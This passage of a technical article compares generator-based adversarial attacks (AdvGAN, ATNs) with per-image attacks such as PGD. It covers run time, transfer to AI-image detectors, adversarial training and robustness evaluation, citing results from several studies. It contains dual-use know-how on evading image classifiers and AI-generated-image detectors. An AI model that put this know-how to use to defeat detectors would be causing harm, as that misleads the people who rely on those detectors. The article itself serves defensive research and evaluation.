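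The run-time comparison omits PGD, which would be a fairer baseline than FGSM because FGSM is a weak attack. Each PGD step takes about as long as FGSM, so ten-step PGD would take around 0.6 seconds for 1,000 images. With an hour of training, AdvGAN would then save time only after about six million images. Speed alone is a poor reason to train a generator against small, fast classifiers. The stronger reason is that the attacker can still use the generator after losing access to the classifier's weights.

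### Faster attacks that transferred less well

Comparing two attacks by time assumes that they are similarly effective. In the 2026 detector study, this was true with white-box access but not when the attacks were used on other detectors. The detectors caught an average of 90.4% of AI-made images without an attack, 68.0% after the generator's attack, 51.1% after MuMoDIG and 45.8% after MIG. The generator therefore lowered the detection rate by about half as much as MIG.

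The per-image attacks could change each pixel by up to 16/255, while the generator had only a soft penalty. But the average size of the changes doesn't explain the gap. With white-box access, the root-mean-square change was 5.7 brightness levels for both the generator and MuMoDIG, and 7.2 for MIG.

Generators sometimes transfer better, though. In the ImageNet benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the generator LTP averaged 75.1% and MIG 47.9%. LTP's feature loss was designed for transfer, whereas Tricker trains on a single detector's output. An attacker who can't query the target model still can't count on speed to make up for weak transfer.

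### Generated examples as training data

The owner of a model has its weights and can compute any gradient, so they don't need a surrogate or a distilled copy. When the model changes, the owner can train a new generator directly against it.

Baluja and Fischer proposed using ATNs for adversarial training. Earlier work had found that adversarial training with gradient attacks protected a classifier only against the kind of attack used in training. They hoped that the more varied examples from ATNs would protect it more widely. Their plan, which they left for future work, has four steps:

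1. Partway through training the classifier, the owner saves a copy and trains several ATNs against it, each for a randomly chosen target class.
2. The ATNs' outputs replace part of each later training batch.
3. The owner uses an altered image only if it still fools the current classifier and stays close enough to the original.
4. When an ATN stops producing such images, the owner trains a new one for another random class.

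The plan is practical because an ATN trains much faster than the classifier. The plan's weak point is its last step, since an ATN may stop working either because the classifier has become robust or because it has learned to resist that particular ATN. The 20 rounds of retraining by Hayes and Danezis suggest the second is common.

The mathematics of adversarial training allows for the same failure. Ideally, the classifier would train on the worst perturbation for each image. A generator that stays within the budget can at best match this:

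$$\max_\theta \sum_x L\big(f(x + G_\theta(x)),\, y\big)\ \le\ \sum_x\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

A generator has to produce perturbations for all images with one set of weights, whereas PGD approximates the worst perturbation for each image separately. Training a classifier on a generator's examples lowers the loss that a generator can cause, but even when that loss becomes small, the loss from the worst perturbation of each image can stay large.

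Jiang, Chen and colleagues found this in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (2018). They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier and a generator together, with a perturbation limit of 0.031 (about 8/255), and then attacked the classifier with 20-step PGD. They tried three generators. The simplest receives only the image, like AdvGAN's. The second also receives the classifier's gradient for that image, and the third perturbs the image twice this way, recomputing the gradient in between.

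| Source of the training examples | Time per pass | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1,311 s | 87.3% | 47.0% |
| Generator, image only | 294 s | 94.5% | 0.01% |
| Generator, image and gradient | 618 s | 85.8% | 51.2% |
| Generator, image and gradient, two steps | 805 s | 85.4% | 54.3% |

Adversarial training with the image-only generator was more than four times as fast as with PGD but gave practically no protection. The classifier changes after every batch, and a generator that receives only the image can't adapt until its own weights are updated. If it also receives the gradient, it has immediate information about what the current classifier is sensitive to. Jiang and colleagues also found training unstable without the gradient.

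When the generator was given the gradient, training with it worked against a strong attack and took 39% to 53% less time than PGD training. The CIFAR-10 result for PGD training comes from Mądry and colleagues, so small differences in set-up may explain part of the gap. But on CIFAR-100, Jiang and colleagues trained the PGD version themselves, and the two generators given the gradient again did better, with 28.7% and 31.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 23.8% for PGD training.

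Such a generator is closer to a learned version of FGSM than to AdvGAN, because it needs the classifier's gradient for every new image. An outside attacker who had lost access to the weights could not run it. The classifier's owner always has the gradient, so for them the requirement only adds computing time.

Other results suggest that an image-only generator can work better if the classifier's training also changes. Baytaş and Deb list a 2019 method by Wang and Yu whose generator also sees only the image, with a penalty on the size of the gradient to stabilize training. It reached 44.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD, compared with 47.3% for PGD training, and was more accurate on clean images.

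Baytaş and Deb train their own generator alongside the classifier. The generator turns random numbers into perturbations that disturb the classifier's features. The classifier learns to label the perturbed images correctly and to keep their features close to those of the clean images. The table compares their CIFAR-10 classifier with a PGD-trained one of the same architecture, at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

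| Attack | PGD-trained classifier | Baytaş and Deb's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 94.2% |
| FGSM | 62.6% | 80.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.9% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 45.3% | 48.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner, 100 steps | 46.5% | 27.5% |
| AdvGAN | 85.0% | 72.4% |

The PGD-trained classifier's accuracy stays at 45% to 47% under 20-step PGD, 100-step PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The generator-trained classifier seems clearly better under 20-step PGD, but its accuracy drops by nine points when PGD takes 100 steps, and the Carlini–Wagner attack lowers it to 27.5%. Baytaş and Deb describe their method's robustness as comparable to that of other methods, which is too generous for CIFAR-10 because a defence should be judged by its result against the strongest attack.

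Besides the generated examples, much of the protection came from a term in the classifier's loss that kept the features together. Without that term, accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 57.5% to 24.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.5% to 6.7% on SVHN.

### Generators as a robustness test

An owner could also train a generator to test a finished model. Any altered image that fools the model shows that it is vulnerable, but the model may still be vulnerable if the generator fails. A model is robust at an image only if no perturbation within the budget fools it, and a generator tries just one. Accuracy under any single attack is therefore an upper limit on the model's true robustness.

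The last row of the table shows how loose that limit can be. Baytaş and Deb trained AdvGAN from scratch against the PGD-trained classifier, with full access to it, and kept the version that attacked best. It lowered accuracy only from 87.3% to 85.0%, while 100-step PGD lowered it by 42 points. An owner who relied on AdvGAN would have concluded that the model was almost immune. Jiang and colleagues got a similar drop of two to three points on their two gradient-trained classifiers without using gradients, by trying 100,000 random perturbations per image.

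Ranking the two classifiers by their robustness to AdvGAN was also misleading. The PGD-trained one was 12.6 points more robust than the other under AdvGAN, but 3.3 points less robust under 100-step PGD.

Two further results suggest that AdvGAN's attacks were weak because of the generator's training rather than the strength of the defence. On SVHN, AdvGAN reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy to 45.3%, while 20-step PGD reduced it to zero. On CIFAR-100, an AdvGAN generator trained against an ordinary classifier reduced the accuracy of Baytaş and Deb's model to 52.2%, while one trained directly against that model reduced it only to 54.5%. The second generator should have done at least as well, because it had access to the model itself.

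A generator can fail because it is too small, because training stopped at a poor solution, or because its loss puts too much weight on keeping the change small. The classifier's owner can't easily tell these failures from real robustness. For instance, two ATNs failed on "volcano", but three others fooled the same classifier.

Per-image attacks are easier to check. An evaluator can add steps or random restarts until the result stops changing, as it nearly did for the PGD-trained classifier between 20 and 100 steps. A generator makes a single pass however much time the evaluator has, and it must be retrained to make it stronger. Giving the generator the classifier's gradient brings its strength closer to that of per-image attacks. Against Jiang and colleagues' two-step classifier, the matching generator reduced accuracy to 52.7%, and 100-step PGD reduced it to 52.1%.

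The break-even calculation also favours per-image attacks here, because an evaluator needs few images. A random sample of 500 gives a model's accuracy to within about 4.4 percentage points. Running MIG on 500 images takes 2.2 hours for D³ and about three minutes for GramNet, and training a generator against either model takes longer. A generator is more useful as a quick first check for an owner who wants to test tens of thousands of images or repeat the test after every small update.

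AdvGAN beat PGD on the public MNIST challenge model, so PGD is not always the strongest attack. Evaluators therefore run several attacks and count an image as safe only if all of them fail.

Some defences make the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. PGD then fails, and so does a generator trained on the same gradient. Jiang and colleagues checked for this with a list of warning signs published by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner in 2018. The signs include one-step attacks beating multi-step attacks, examples transferred from another model beating white-box attacks, and random search succeeding where gradients fail. Attack success should also rise with the perturbation budget and reach 100% once there is no limit. If a model fails these checks, an attack that uses no gradients, such as Square, is a better test than PGD or a generator.
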